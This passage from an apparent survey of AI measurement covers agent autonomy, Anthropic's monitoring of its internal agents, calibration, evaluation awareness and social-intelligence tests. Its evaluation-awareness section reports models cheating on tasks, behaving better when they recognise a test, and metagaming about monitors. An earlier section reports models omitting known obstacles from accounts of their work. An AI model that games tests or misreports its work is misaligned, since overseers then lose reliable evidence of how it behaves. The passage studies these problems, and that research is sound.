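| Competence: the agent makes fewer mistakes | 6.1 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Trust: the user checks mainly the risky steps | 10 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 0 |
| Inattention: the user checks less of everything | 10 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 1.3 |

Someone who saw only the interventions could not tell the last three rows apart. Trust and inattention even leave the same number of mistakes uncorrected, and differ only in which mistakes those are. Easier tasks would also explain fewer interventions, since they too produce fewer mistakes.

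Competence probably explains at least part of the fall at Anthropic. Over the same months, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, which would be unlikely if users had merely stopped checking its work. But Claude judged which tasks were hardest and whether they had succeeded. If it misses the same mistakes as a careless user, it could have counted failed tasks as successes.

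Experienced users outside Anthropic give the agent more freedom but also interrupt it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. A beginner who can refuse an action before it happens has less need to interrupt. But interruptions per turn are a poor measure of vigilance if the turns contain different amounts of work. If an experienced user's average turn had twice as many actions as a beginner's, the experienced user would interrupt less often per action.

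People also interrupt Claude for reasons other than mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%, and in 17% they stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, they already had enough help to continue by themselves. Claude also stops on its own, and on complex tasks it asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. An agent that asks many unnecessary questions will have shorter turns, and users may interrupt it less because it is often waiting for them.

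A more direct test would be to plant known mistakes in an agent's work and count how many its users catch. If they caught most of the serious ones, that would be evidence that they were paying attention, even if they rarely intervened otherwise.

### How much research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a coordinated slowdown. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the new measurements as part of that plan. The company wanted the public to know more of what AI developers know about their own progress.

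The index uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after a database that breaks American jobs down into tasks. Epoch AI did the same for AI research, with more than 60 tasks in six categories, because a general entry such as "develop solutions involving computer hardware and software" covers almost everything an AI engineer does. Its scale applies to each task separately:

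| Level | Contribution of AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Marginal: occasional help with lookups, ideas or polishing text |
| 2 | Assists: speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of the driving |
| 3 | Collaborates: does large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Leads: does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous: does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

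The hypothetical coding agent would be at level 4 in both runs, since the programmer gave it a general request and approved its output. It makes no difference on this scale whether she approved 300 separate actions or only the final result.

Epoch AI's staff rated their own list of tasks and called the ratings "quite subjective". Anthropic built a larger list. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, with 378 at the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader assigned the levels.

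Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, compared with less than 1% in February. Raj adds in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or higher, and that no measured area was fully autonomous. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that a level 5 system would have to identify a problem, work out what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement. This top level therefore requires the ability to work unaided, permission to do so, and some choice of goals.

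The jump from 1% to 26% looks enormous partly because the index counts only work above a threshold. Suppose the degree of automation follows a bell curve across tasks, and the curve moved up between February and August without changing shape. With 26% of the work at level 4 and 64% at level 3 in August, the average task would have risen by a little less than one level. This is still fast for six months, but it means Claude went from doing large parts of many tasks under close direction to doing most of them under supervision. If the trend continued, the share above the threshold would keep growing quickly for a while, then more slowly as fewer tasks remained below it.

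The index also doesn't measure how well the work turned out or how much correction it needed. A 26% share of tasks may not be a 26% share of working hours, or of the work that matters for the next model. In a statement printed by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's later assessment as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

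Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. Claude might overrate its own contribution, or underrate it, as it did when it saw human involvement in actions that had none. Human raters would be biased too, since researchers may not like to admit how little of a task they still do. The most useful check would be to have outsiders rate a random sample of the same tasks and publish how often they agree with Claude.

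Anthropic also reported how closely it monitors its agents. In August, about 30,000 were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week and passed about 50 of them to people. Researchers presumably also check the agents they have set to work themselves, but the central monitoring is almost entirely automatic. These agents are "left alone" only if supervision by software doesn't count. If autonomy means acting without a person directing, approving or correcting, it doesn't count, and the agents are highly autonomous.

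### Differences within one workflow

*ZGCM-1* (2026) describes how a team at the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing used agents throughout the development of a small language model. Each researcher directed groups of agents that processed data, ran experiments and operated the computers. Nine core contributors then rated the agents' autonomy higher in experimentation, monitoring and deployment than in designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms, which depended more on human judgement.

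The sample is small, with nine people rating their own project, and they may have been reluctant to credit agents with the most prestigious work. But the pattern agrees with OpenAI's internal figures, in which agents did far better at monitoring training runs than at building the environments for them. One would also expect this pattern from how easily people can check each kind of work. They can spot a failed deployment within minutes, but may not discover a poor architecture until after an expensive training run.

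A single level for a whole workflow hides these differences, and so does the share of steps that an agent leads. In a project of eight one-hour steps, two of which need a person, the agent handles 75% of the steps however they are arranged. It can work alone for six hours if the two human steps come first, but for no more than two hours at a time if they come third and sixth. A company could therefore double or triple the length of unattended work by moving human decisions to the start of a project, without changing the model.

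### Measures that need no AI judge

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes metrics to show how far AI research has been automated and whether people can still oversee it. Some measure ability through tests on research tasks and randomised comparisons of people working with and without AI. Others use records that a company could compile without relying on a model's judgement. Each of these could also change for reasons unrelated to automation.

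| Metric | Expected change with more automation | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' use of time | Less time on coding, more on checking | More staff in management |
| Number of researchers | Fewer for the same output | Budget cuts |
| Capital's share of research spending | More for computers relative to people | More expensive chips |
| Lists of what AI may do | More permissions | New tools that need their own entries |
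| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | More frequent | A broader definition of "high-stakes" |

Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. For example, they would be seriously concerned if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while people also found more defects in its work. They also propose looking back at how well oversight worked. This could help distinguish competence from inattention, but they expect it to require the most effort of the oversight metrics.

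They distinguish an organisation's capacity for oversight from the oversight it achieves. A company may have enough experts and good monitoring tools but not use them, because checking costs money or because people are negligent. Automation can strengthen or weaken oversight. It frees researchers to check more, and agents leave detailed logs of what they did. But if researchers stop working with the code themselves, they may lose the knowledge they need to notice a mistake.

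Companies would supply most of these figures, which gives them some control over the impression the figures make. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside groups use public sources to estimate the number of researchers and the amount of computing power used, and that governments collect sensitive figures in confidence. Anthropic has published figures for a sample week in July 2026. Raj reports that safety work received about 6% of the computing power for AI research, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. Computing power is relatively easy to verify, but it is a rough measure of effort because some safety research needs many people and little computing power.

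### Autonomy as a design choice

One objection to all these measures is that autonomy isn't progress. Morris and colleagues treat it as a choice about how to deploy a system, separate from what the system can do. A company could make its agents more autonomous by removing every approval step, without changing the models, and the results would probably be worse. It could also reduce autonomy on purpose. According to a report in 凤凰网, Anthropic's figures would be expected to change if developers coordinated a slowdown. More autonomy may also be undesirable. Mitchell and colleagues (2025), whom Anthropic cites, argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents because the risk grows with autonomy.

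The objection holds for authority, because a longer list of permissions shows only that people decided to grant more of them, and that decision may be a bad one. The objection also applies to much of the data on unattended work, because Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent exercises.

But designers can choose only among the options the technology allows. In 2022, anyone could have let a language model work unattended on a large software project for a day, but it would have produced nothing useful. Morris and colleagues accept this too, holding that greater ability makes higher levels of autonomy possible without making them the right choice for every task.

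Progress can mean that a system needs less supervision to do work of the same quality. Suppose an agent completes 90 of 100 tasks acceptably when a person approves each step, but only 40 when it works alone. A year later, its successor completes 92 with approval and 85 alone. A company could have let the agent work alone in either year, but doing so would have led to 50 more failed tasks in the first year and only seven more in the second. Someone who tested only the supervised agents would have seen almost no improvement.

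Few published figures allow this comparison. Anthropic's early data on its own staff come closest, because they show that success on the hardest tasks rose while interventions fell. A proper test would give old and new models the same tasks, with and without supervision, and have people judge the results without knowing which was which.

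## Self-monitoring

A system monitors itself when it tracks its own knowledge, errors and actions and uses that information. Psychologists call this metacognition in humans, and many AI researchers use the same word. A student uses metacognition when she realises that she hasn't understood a paragraph and rereads it. An agent that works for hours without supervision saves its owner little time unless it notices most of its own mistakes, because somebody would otherwise have to check everything afterwards.

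### Knowing, reporting and acting

Self-monitoring covers several abilities. An agent that translates contracts might assess a particular answer, for example by judging that its translation of clause 12 is probably wrong. It might know its general abilities before it sees the contract, such as that it is good at German but poor at Estonian. It might report its internal states, for example by saying that it is unsure. It might also act on any of this by looking up a term, asking the client or leaving the clause to a human translator.

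A system can have one of these abilities and lack another. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's report that the two models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing their work. If the models had detected the obstacles, the failure was in their reporting rather than their judgement. Agents also do the reverse, writing that they are unsure but carrying on regardless.

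Self-monitoring does not require consciousness. A hard disk detects errors in the data it reads and tries again, but few people think it has experiences. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, notes that self-awareness and subjective experience occur together in humans but are not necessarily the same thing. A high score on a self-monitoring test therefore does not show whether a system is conscious.

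Self-monitoring also differs from monitoring by others. For example, separate software automatically blocks some actions by Anthropic's agents. If an agent would have gone ahead without that software, it deserves no credit for stopping. A low accident rate in practice doesn't show which kind of monitoring prevented the accidents.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a system is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Discrimination is the degree to which a system's stated confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

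Suppose three systems each answer 100 questions, give a percentage confidence for each answer, and get 70 right. System A always gives 70%. System B gives 60% when it is right and 50% when it is wrong. System C gives 90% for 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 40% for the other 40, of which 16 are right. A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. B's confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones but is badly calibrated.

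The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence and calculate

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in group k, N is the total number of answers, accuracyₖ is the share of answers in group k that are correct, and confidenceₖ is their average confidence. For B, this gives 0.7 × |1 − 0.6| + 0.3 × |0 − 0.5| = 0.43.

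A common measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For every possible cut-off, the curve plots the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. The area equals

AUC = P(c₊ > c₋) + ½ P(c₊ = c₋)

where c₊ is the confidence of a randomly chosen right answer and c₋ that of a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

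| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (0 is best) | 0 | 0.43 | 0 |
| AUC (1 is best) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Mistakes a user finds, on average, by checking the 30 least confident answers | 9 | 30 | 18 |
| Net gain from using only answers above 75% confidence | 0 | 0 | 36 |

The last row assumes that a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, so an answer is worth using only if its chance of being right is above 75%. C's 60 confident answers gain 54 points and lose 18. A and B never give a confidence above 75%, so the user uses none of their answers and scores 0, even though B's confidence perfectly separated its 70 right answers from its wrong ones. A user needs only discrimination to decide which answers to check first, but also needs calibration to apply a fixed threshold.

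B is easy to correct, because reading its "60%" as 100% and its "50%" as 0% reduces the ECE to zero. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) argues that such after-the-fact corrections, including the common method of temperature scaling, cannot count as better metacognition because they leave the model itself unchanged. No such correction would help A, since it gives every answer the same confidence.

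Good discrimination doesn't prove self-knowledge either. A model can give low confidence to questions that look difficult for anyone, much as a stranger could guess that you don't know the population of Tuvalu. This makes its answers more reliable in practice but requires no information about itself. People also rely on such cues. The same work cites an experiment by Rhodes and Castel, whose subjects were more confident that they would remember words printed in large type.

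### Early tests of what models know

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. In a multiple-choice test, the probability it gives to "B" can serve as its confidence in that answer, even if nobody asks how sure it is. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that large models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The study also had models judge whether their own written answers were true, and trained them to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. This ability to predict carried over only partly to new kinds of question.

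Ackerman describes this sort of calibration as a rudimentary, implicit form of self-knowledge. The model's probabilities contain information about its mistakes, but the model may not be able to use that information to decide anything.

In long reasoning, confidence in the final answer comes too late to be of much use. If the fourth step of a ten-step calculation is wrong, the model should ideally detect the error before the fifth. *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Meta-Cognition, but Need a Good Lens* (Ma, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a way to test how well existing measures reveal a model's awareness of errors in individual steps. One such measure is perplexity, which is high when the model assigns a low probability to its own text.

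### Games that need no self-report

Because animals can't say how sure they are, psychologists let them skip trials they are uncertain about and check whether they skip the ones they would have failed. Ackerman adapted this method to language models released between early 2024 and August 2025.

In the Delegate Game, a model first takes a test, which shows what it gets right on its own. It then sees a record of how a fictitious teammate did on similar questions. To maximise the team's score, it must choose whether to answer each new question itself or pass it to the teammate. The questions came from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual ones, both in multiple-choice and short-answer versions.

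A model might delegate simply because a question looks hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for the question's subject, its length, the share of characters that weren't letters and, for GPQA, how difficult people rated it. For some models, he also controlled for the model's own guess of how many college-educated people would know the answer. He then measured the remaining correlation between answering correctly on the first test and choosing to answer in the game.

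Many models showed a statistically significant correlation, but none of the 17 exceeded 0.3 on any of the four question sets. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation that the controls leave unexplained. Ackerman also used a more sensitive measure, which compares delegation with how widely the model spread its probability over the possible answers. On this measure, the best model's correlation came close to 0.5, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Newer models generally did better.

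Few models gained anything from this knowledge. If a model and its teammate each get half the questions right, the model could raise the team's score from 50% to about 75% by delegating exactly the questions it would get wrong. In the experiment, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the better of the two players, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. OpenAI's models almost always answered the questions themselves, and some models rarely delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record. Several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often than other questions, although they were relatively good at them.

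The Second Chance Game tests whether a model knows what it would answer. Ackerman shows it a question from the first test, tells it that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing that answer, and asks for a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it said before. But models often change an answer after a small change in wording, so he also told them, as a control, that their earlier answer had been lost. The score is

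(change rate in the game − change rate in the control) / (1 − change rate in the control)

If a model changes 20% of its answers in the control and 60% in the game, it scores 0.5. At best, models changed their answers about half as often as they should have.

Ackerman then looked for strategies that could raise the score without self-knowledge. A model that chose at random would do no better than chance on questions it had first got wrong, and one that chose an implausible option would rarely pick its original second choice. A model that added noise to its decision would spread its probability more widely than before. None of these strategies explained the results of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini on either multiple-choice set. These models could apparently anticipate their own answers to some degree without being trained to do so.

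The games are good evidence of a weak ability, because a model can't win them by describing itself well. Ackerman concedes that developers may have taught some models which types of question they are bad at, although this seems unlikely for obscure facts. All the models he tested are at least a year old, and the newer ones did better, so current models may well score higher, but we can't tell from his results by how much.

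### Foreseeing failure on longer tasks

An agent also has to judge whether it can finish a task that takes hours, and to revise its estimate when things go badly. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models could predict their own success. All the models were overconfident, but most distinguished tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail better than chance. On tasks with many steps, several models became more overconfident as they progressed. Only some models became more selective after seeing their own failures.

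The earlier example shows how overconfidence leads to losses. If a success gains 1 and a failure loses 3, an agent that completes 60% of its tasks but expects to complete 80% will attempt them all and lose 0.6 per task on average. An agent with a modest success rate and a realistic view of it would be more valuable to its owner, because it would decline most of these tasks.

Standard benchmarks rarely measure self-monitoring. MMAU, a benchmark that Lassiter and Bent describe, tests whether agents can correct themselves, but not in an interactive environment, where a mistake can change what the agent has to do next. The data on Claude Code in the previous section show how often the agent asked for clarification. To learn whether it asked at the right moments, researchers would also have to know which tasks it would have failed without asking.

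### Introspection and learned talk

Introspection is access to one's own internal states. Testing it by asking language models about themselves is unreliable, because Ackerman calls them "almost preternaturally ill-suited to trustworthy self reports". Their training text includes many descriptions of doubt, effort and sudden insight, so a model can convincingly describe its own hesitation whether or not the description matches anything inside it.

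*AwarenessBench* (2026) nevertheless includes a questionnaire of 18 questions from a scale that psychologists use for people, partly to allow a direct comparison between people and models. According to the paper, people or models with little metacognition usually lack access to their internal states, so a high score is often evidence of metacognition. This argument is weak for a model trained on text about metacognition, because the model could pick the answers that make a good impression without having the ability. The questionnaire has no right answers to check against, so its scores would be more informative if they predicted success in a task like the Delegate Game.

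Other experiments test whether a model knows things about itself that it could hardly have learned from text. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model still predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, which suggests that it used information the records did not contain. But it may simply have worked out what it would answer, which is useful self-knowledge, though much less than an ability to observe its own reasoning.

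Anthropic went further in 2025 by changing a model's internal state and asking the model about the change. In the main experiment of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey recorded the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, such as bread. He then added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 control trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one.

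The controls are needed because a model that always said yes would be right whenever there was an injection. The concept could also make the model more likely to write "bread" without any introspection, so a correct answer has to report an injected thought before naming it. The result is hard to explain as the model repeating things it learned to say in training, since nothing in the conversation revealed the concept. But the model missed about four in five injections, and the experiment doesn't show that its everyday explanations of its behaviour are true. In Ackerman's Delegate Game, the same model volunteered reasons for its decisions that often contradicted each other.

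Researchers in 2026 still disagree about how to interpret such results. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) holds that they prove self-reports are not purely invented, and asks whether training distorts those reports. If developers train a model to deny having inner states, its denials are no better evidence than another model's claims to have them. The review *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) considers it unclear whether models have genuine metacognition or simulate memorised patterns. That uncertainty seems justified for most of what models write about themselves, but *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* seems right about the specific states that researchers have tested in controlled experiments.

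No single test can settle whether a model is capable of introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) lists several approaches, including checking whether a model's stated confidence is calibrated, searching its internal activity for signs of confidence or truthfulness, and testing whether it can report that activity. A positive result on one test doesn't imply a positive result on another. For example, a researcher might find a clear signal of doubt inside a model that never mentions the doubt or acts on it.

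### When models recognise a test

Models can also learn something about their situation, including whether they are being tested. Researchers call this ability to recognise a test evaluation awareness. It interferes with measurement because a test of how a system tends to behave is useful only if the system behaves similarly outside the test. An employee who recognises a mystery shopper may be politer than usual, so the shop's owner learns little about how the employee treats other customers.

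OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models get better at recognising artificial situations as they become more capable, so a setting that seemed realistic to one generation may look staged to the next. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the finding to Neo Research and names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models.

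METR examined a related ability in November 2026. According to METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor used AI agents to investigate 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend) and 36 tests of capability. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looks fake or the task looks like a trap. A model with this ability could, in principle, behave well only when a test concerns its behaviour. The finding does not show whether models do this, or whether they can tell either kind of test from real use.

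Some early evidence suggests that a recent model adjusts its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task they could pass by cheating, with and without a statement that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Model | Runs with cheating, no statement | Runs with cheating, with the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
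| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The older model cheated almost as often after it had been told, while the newer one mostly stopped. But these results come from a single task and a few days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a flawed task that nobody had designed as a trap, so its low rate of cheating on traps may understate how often it cheats.

OpenAI found a gap in the other direction, with models respecting warnings less often in a test than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings and compared the results with similar cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The gap for the six models ranged from 10 to 37 percentage points.

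What the models thought the test was for seems to explain this. They succeeded in 61% of attempts when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 23% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. For example, if a model finds a note asking it not to delete a folder and suspects that an attacker planted it, the model may think that ignoring the note is the right answer. The comparison doesn't prove that wrong guesses caused the failures, because clearer cases may have made both the purpose and the right action easier to see.

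Hsu and Arnesen also counted how often the models wrote in their reasoning that they were in a test. The models did this in 57% to 84% of the test cases, but also in 5% to 24% of the real ones. These false alarms matter because real use is far more common than testing. If a model writes that it is in a test in 70% of tests and 14% of real sessions, and one session in a thousand is a test, it is right only about once in 200 times. A model that changed its behaviour whenever it wrote this would therefore also change it for many ordinary users.

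A test can still be useful when models show evaluation awareness. OpenAI reports that models with better scores in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test could help to rank them even though it gave the wrong rates. However, the comparison covered only six models and matched test cases to real ones only approximately. The ranking could also be wrong if one model recognised the test much more often than another, or guessed its purpose better.

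Evaluation awareness has already prevented testers from reaching a conclusion in some cases. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* cites Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, according to which outside testers at Apollo Research gave this awareness as a reason they could not properly assess the model's alignment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that it has also influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests.

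A model metagames when it reasons about who will grade or supervise it, much as a tabletop player might use knowledge from outside the story to decide what a character does. OpenAI stresses that metagaming is harmless in itself but is a precondition for getting around monitoring, and that models may not always put it into words. Counts based on written reasoning can therefore miss some of it. thezvi describes GPT-6 Astra as highly aware of tests, sometimes without saying so, and quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of awareness.

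One remedy is to make tests more like real use. OpenAI takes past conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them, while another model simulates the replies of any software the new model calls. Small inconsistencies in these replies can still reveal that the conversation is simulated. OpenAI also monitors its models during actual work, where there is no test to recognise. But monitoring software misses some misconduct, and a rare failure may take months to appear.

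## Social intelligence

A model that guesses the purpose of a test is reasoning about the people who designed it. This takes some social intelligence, the ability to perceive and interpret what others think, want and feel, and to respond appropriately. Agents need this ability to work with colleagues, customers and other agents. Researchers have tried to measure it with imitation games, children's stories, simulated negotiations and appeals for real money.

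### The parts of social intelligence

Suppose a landlord uses an AI agent to arrange a repair with a tenant. The agent needs several abilities.

| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Inferring beliefs | It realises that the tenant thinks she will have to pay |
| Adapting | It stops offering mornings after she has refused two |
| Cooperating | It finds a date that suits the tenant, the landlord and the plumber |
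| Following norms | It doesn't message her at midnight or mention her neighbour's debts |
| Influencing | It persuades her to accept Thursday |

People can have some of these abilities without the others. A con artist is good at reading and influencing people but ignores social norms, while a shy person may understand others well but have little influence on them. AI systems can be just as uneven. The OpenAI agents that attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026 cooperated with one another while breaking other people's rules.

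Users' impressions are an unreliable measure of an AI system's social intelligence. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) warns in *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* that people tend to believe AI systems are socially responsive even when they are not. For example, a chatbot that writes "That must be frustrating" may have detected the user's mood, or it may write this after every complaint.

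### What Turing's test measures

In Turing's test, a person and a machine each try to convince an interrogator that they are human. Turing thought that interrogators who could not tell the two apart would have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent.

Some researchers have used an easier version of the Turing test, in which the interrogator talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 49.7% of games. They were evidently suspicious, since they judged real people to be human in only 66%.

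*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used the original version of the test, in which the interrogator talks to a human and a machine at the same time. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 online workers, and analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes. Some models received only background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also given the persona of a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and mostly writes fewer than five words at a time. For comparison, the study included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

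The table shows how often interrogators took the machine for the human. Random guessing would give 50%.

| System | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the real people it competed against. The students may have been harder to fool because they could ask about things fellow students would know, such as where to have lunch on campus.

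Jones and Bergen describe the Turing test as a measure of humanlikeness, not a direct measure of intelligence. It shows whether a system can stand in for a person without anyone noticing, and whether it can deceive. The interrogators' approach supports this reading. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about subjects such as opinions, feelings and humour in half, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was even a fairly reliable sign of being human. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect from an AI.

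Much of the credit arguably belongs to whoever wrote the persona. The researchers chose it after trying five prompts on seven models, and without it GPT-4.5 fooled few students. They argue that this distinction doesn't matter, because a developer could train a model to behave the same way. That reply is convincing if the question is whether machines can pass for people, but less so if it is how well the model understands people, since a person had already worked out that short, dry replies seem human. The custom harness for ARC-AGI-3 raised the same problem, because the people who built it had seen some of the games.

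They also argue that stylistic tricks cannot explain the result, because the model had to seem more human than a real person. But a real student who answers politely and in full sentences may sound more like a chatbot than a model that types four words of slang would. Short replies also give the interrogator less to judge. A longer test, or one that paid interrogators for correct answers, would be harder.

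### Apprentices and household agents

Kenneth Forbus, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, would judge AI systems by how well they take part in human life. He made the case in *Software Social Organisms* (Forbus, 2016). With some premises that he and his colleagues state elsewhere, the argument runs as follows:

1. Naturally intelligent systems are organisms, and according to Forbus, Klenk and Hinrichs, all the ones we know are very social.
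2. We cannot look inside the people and animals we work with. In the same way, as Forbus and Hinrichs (2017) argue in *Analogy and Qualitative Representations in the Companion Cognitive Architecture*, an AI system should work with people on their terms, through natural means such as language and sketches, and should keep learning over long periods.
3. Achieving human-level AI therefore amounts to learning how to build software social organisms that are smart enough.
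4. Such systems would learn as apprentices do, so progress would appear as a growing ability to take part in our culture.
5. Taking part has several dimensions, including the means of interaction, the range of subjects and the level of knowledge compared with people. No single test can therefore measure it.

The third step is the weakest. Every animal that flies flaps its wings at least some of the time, but aeroplanes fly without flapping. Octopuses also cast doubt on the first premise, because they solve problems well and live mostly alone. Forbus could reply that no octopus has human-level intelligence. His advice about measurement is still sound without the claim that intelligence has to be social, because anyone who wants AI systems to work among people needs to know whether they can.

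An apprentice in an accounts office might ask about every invoice in the first month and only about unusual ones in the sixth. One could measure this progress by counting how often colleagues have to correct the apprentice, how often they have to repeat a correction, and how many kinds of work the apprentice can do. A benchmark that starts each task afresh records none of this. These measures also connect social intelligence with autonomy, since the apprentices in Northwestern University's account of Forbus's work begin as assistants and gradually need less direction.

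Participation is hard to quantify, however, and Forbus's own group has often used exams. Forbus and Hinrichs report that their system learned from teaching material in simplified English and sketches, then correctly answered 11 of 14 questions from a New York school examination. This result shows that the system can learn from instruction, but not whether anyone would want it as a colleague.

Peng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The Tong Test*, propose putting an agent in a simulated home with objects and other agents, including humans. ("Tong" is the Chinese word for "general".) They define a task as

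T = (φ_initial, φ_target)

where φ_initial is the set of all situations that count as the start and φ_target the set of all that count as success. For example, the cup may be empty in the first and full in the second. A situation includes what each agent believes as well as where things are. Filling the cup is thus a physical task, and making sure that someone knows where the cup is would be a social one.

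The agent must also find tasks for itself. The testers might place a cup dangerously close to the edge of a table, give no instructions, and see whether the agent moves it. If it does, Peng and colleagues would take this as a sign that it values safety. They also ask what the agent would do about a crying baby, or a small child who wants sharp scissors. The test gives the agent six scores, for vision, language, reasoning, movement, learning and values. *General Testing*, the website of BIGAI, the institute behind the test, adds direct comparisons with human children in tasks such as tidying a room.

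This would cover much that a typed conversation leaves out, but a single action is weak evidence of a value. An agent may move a cup away from the edge of a table because it cares about safety, because it likes tidy tables, or because its training included many similar examples. Taking the initiative can also be wrong, as when an agent throws away papers that the owner deliberately left on the floor. An agent's level in each dimension is the highest at which it can complete the tasks, so an agent that completes some hard tasks but fails many easy ones could get too high a score.

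The NESS (2023) objected that the proposal lists features of general intelligence without quite specifying a test that anyone could run. In Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel calls such environments useful tools but not definitive measuring devices, because general intelligence, unlike temperature, has no precise definition. Both points seem fair. Jones and Bergen's win rates give a finer measure than a pass or a fail, which weakens Peng and colleagues' criticism that Turing's test gives only those two results. Peng and colleagues' other criticism, that the result depends on the judge, is better supported, since Llama's win rate differed by 20 points between students and online workers.

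### False beliefs and small changes

Psychologists use false-belief tasks to study theory of mind, the attribution of beliefs, desires and intentions to others. In one version, a girl finds a bag she has never seen before. It contains popcorn, but the label says "chocolate", and she cannot see inside. Participants must say what she thinks is in the bag. Young children often answer "popcorn". The correct answer, "chocolate", requires participants to distinguish what they know from what she knows.

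Language models soon did well at false-belief stories. In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in them spontaneously. In the 2024 version of his study, GPT-4 solved 75% of 40 tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. To solve a task, a model also had to answer correctly in control stories where the character's belief was true.

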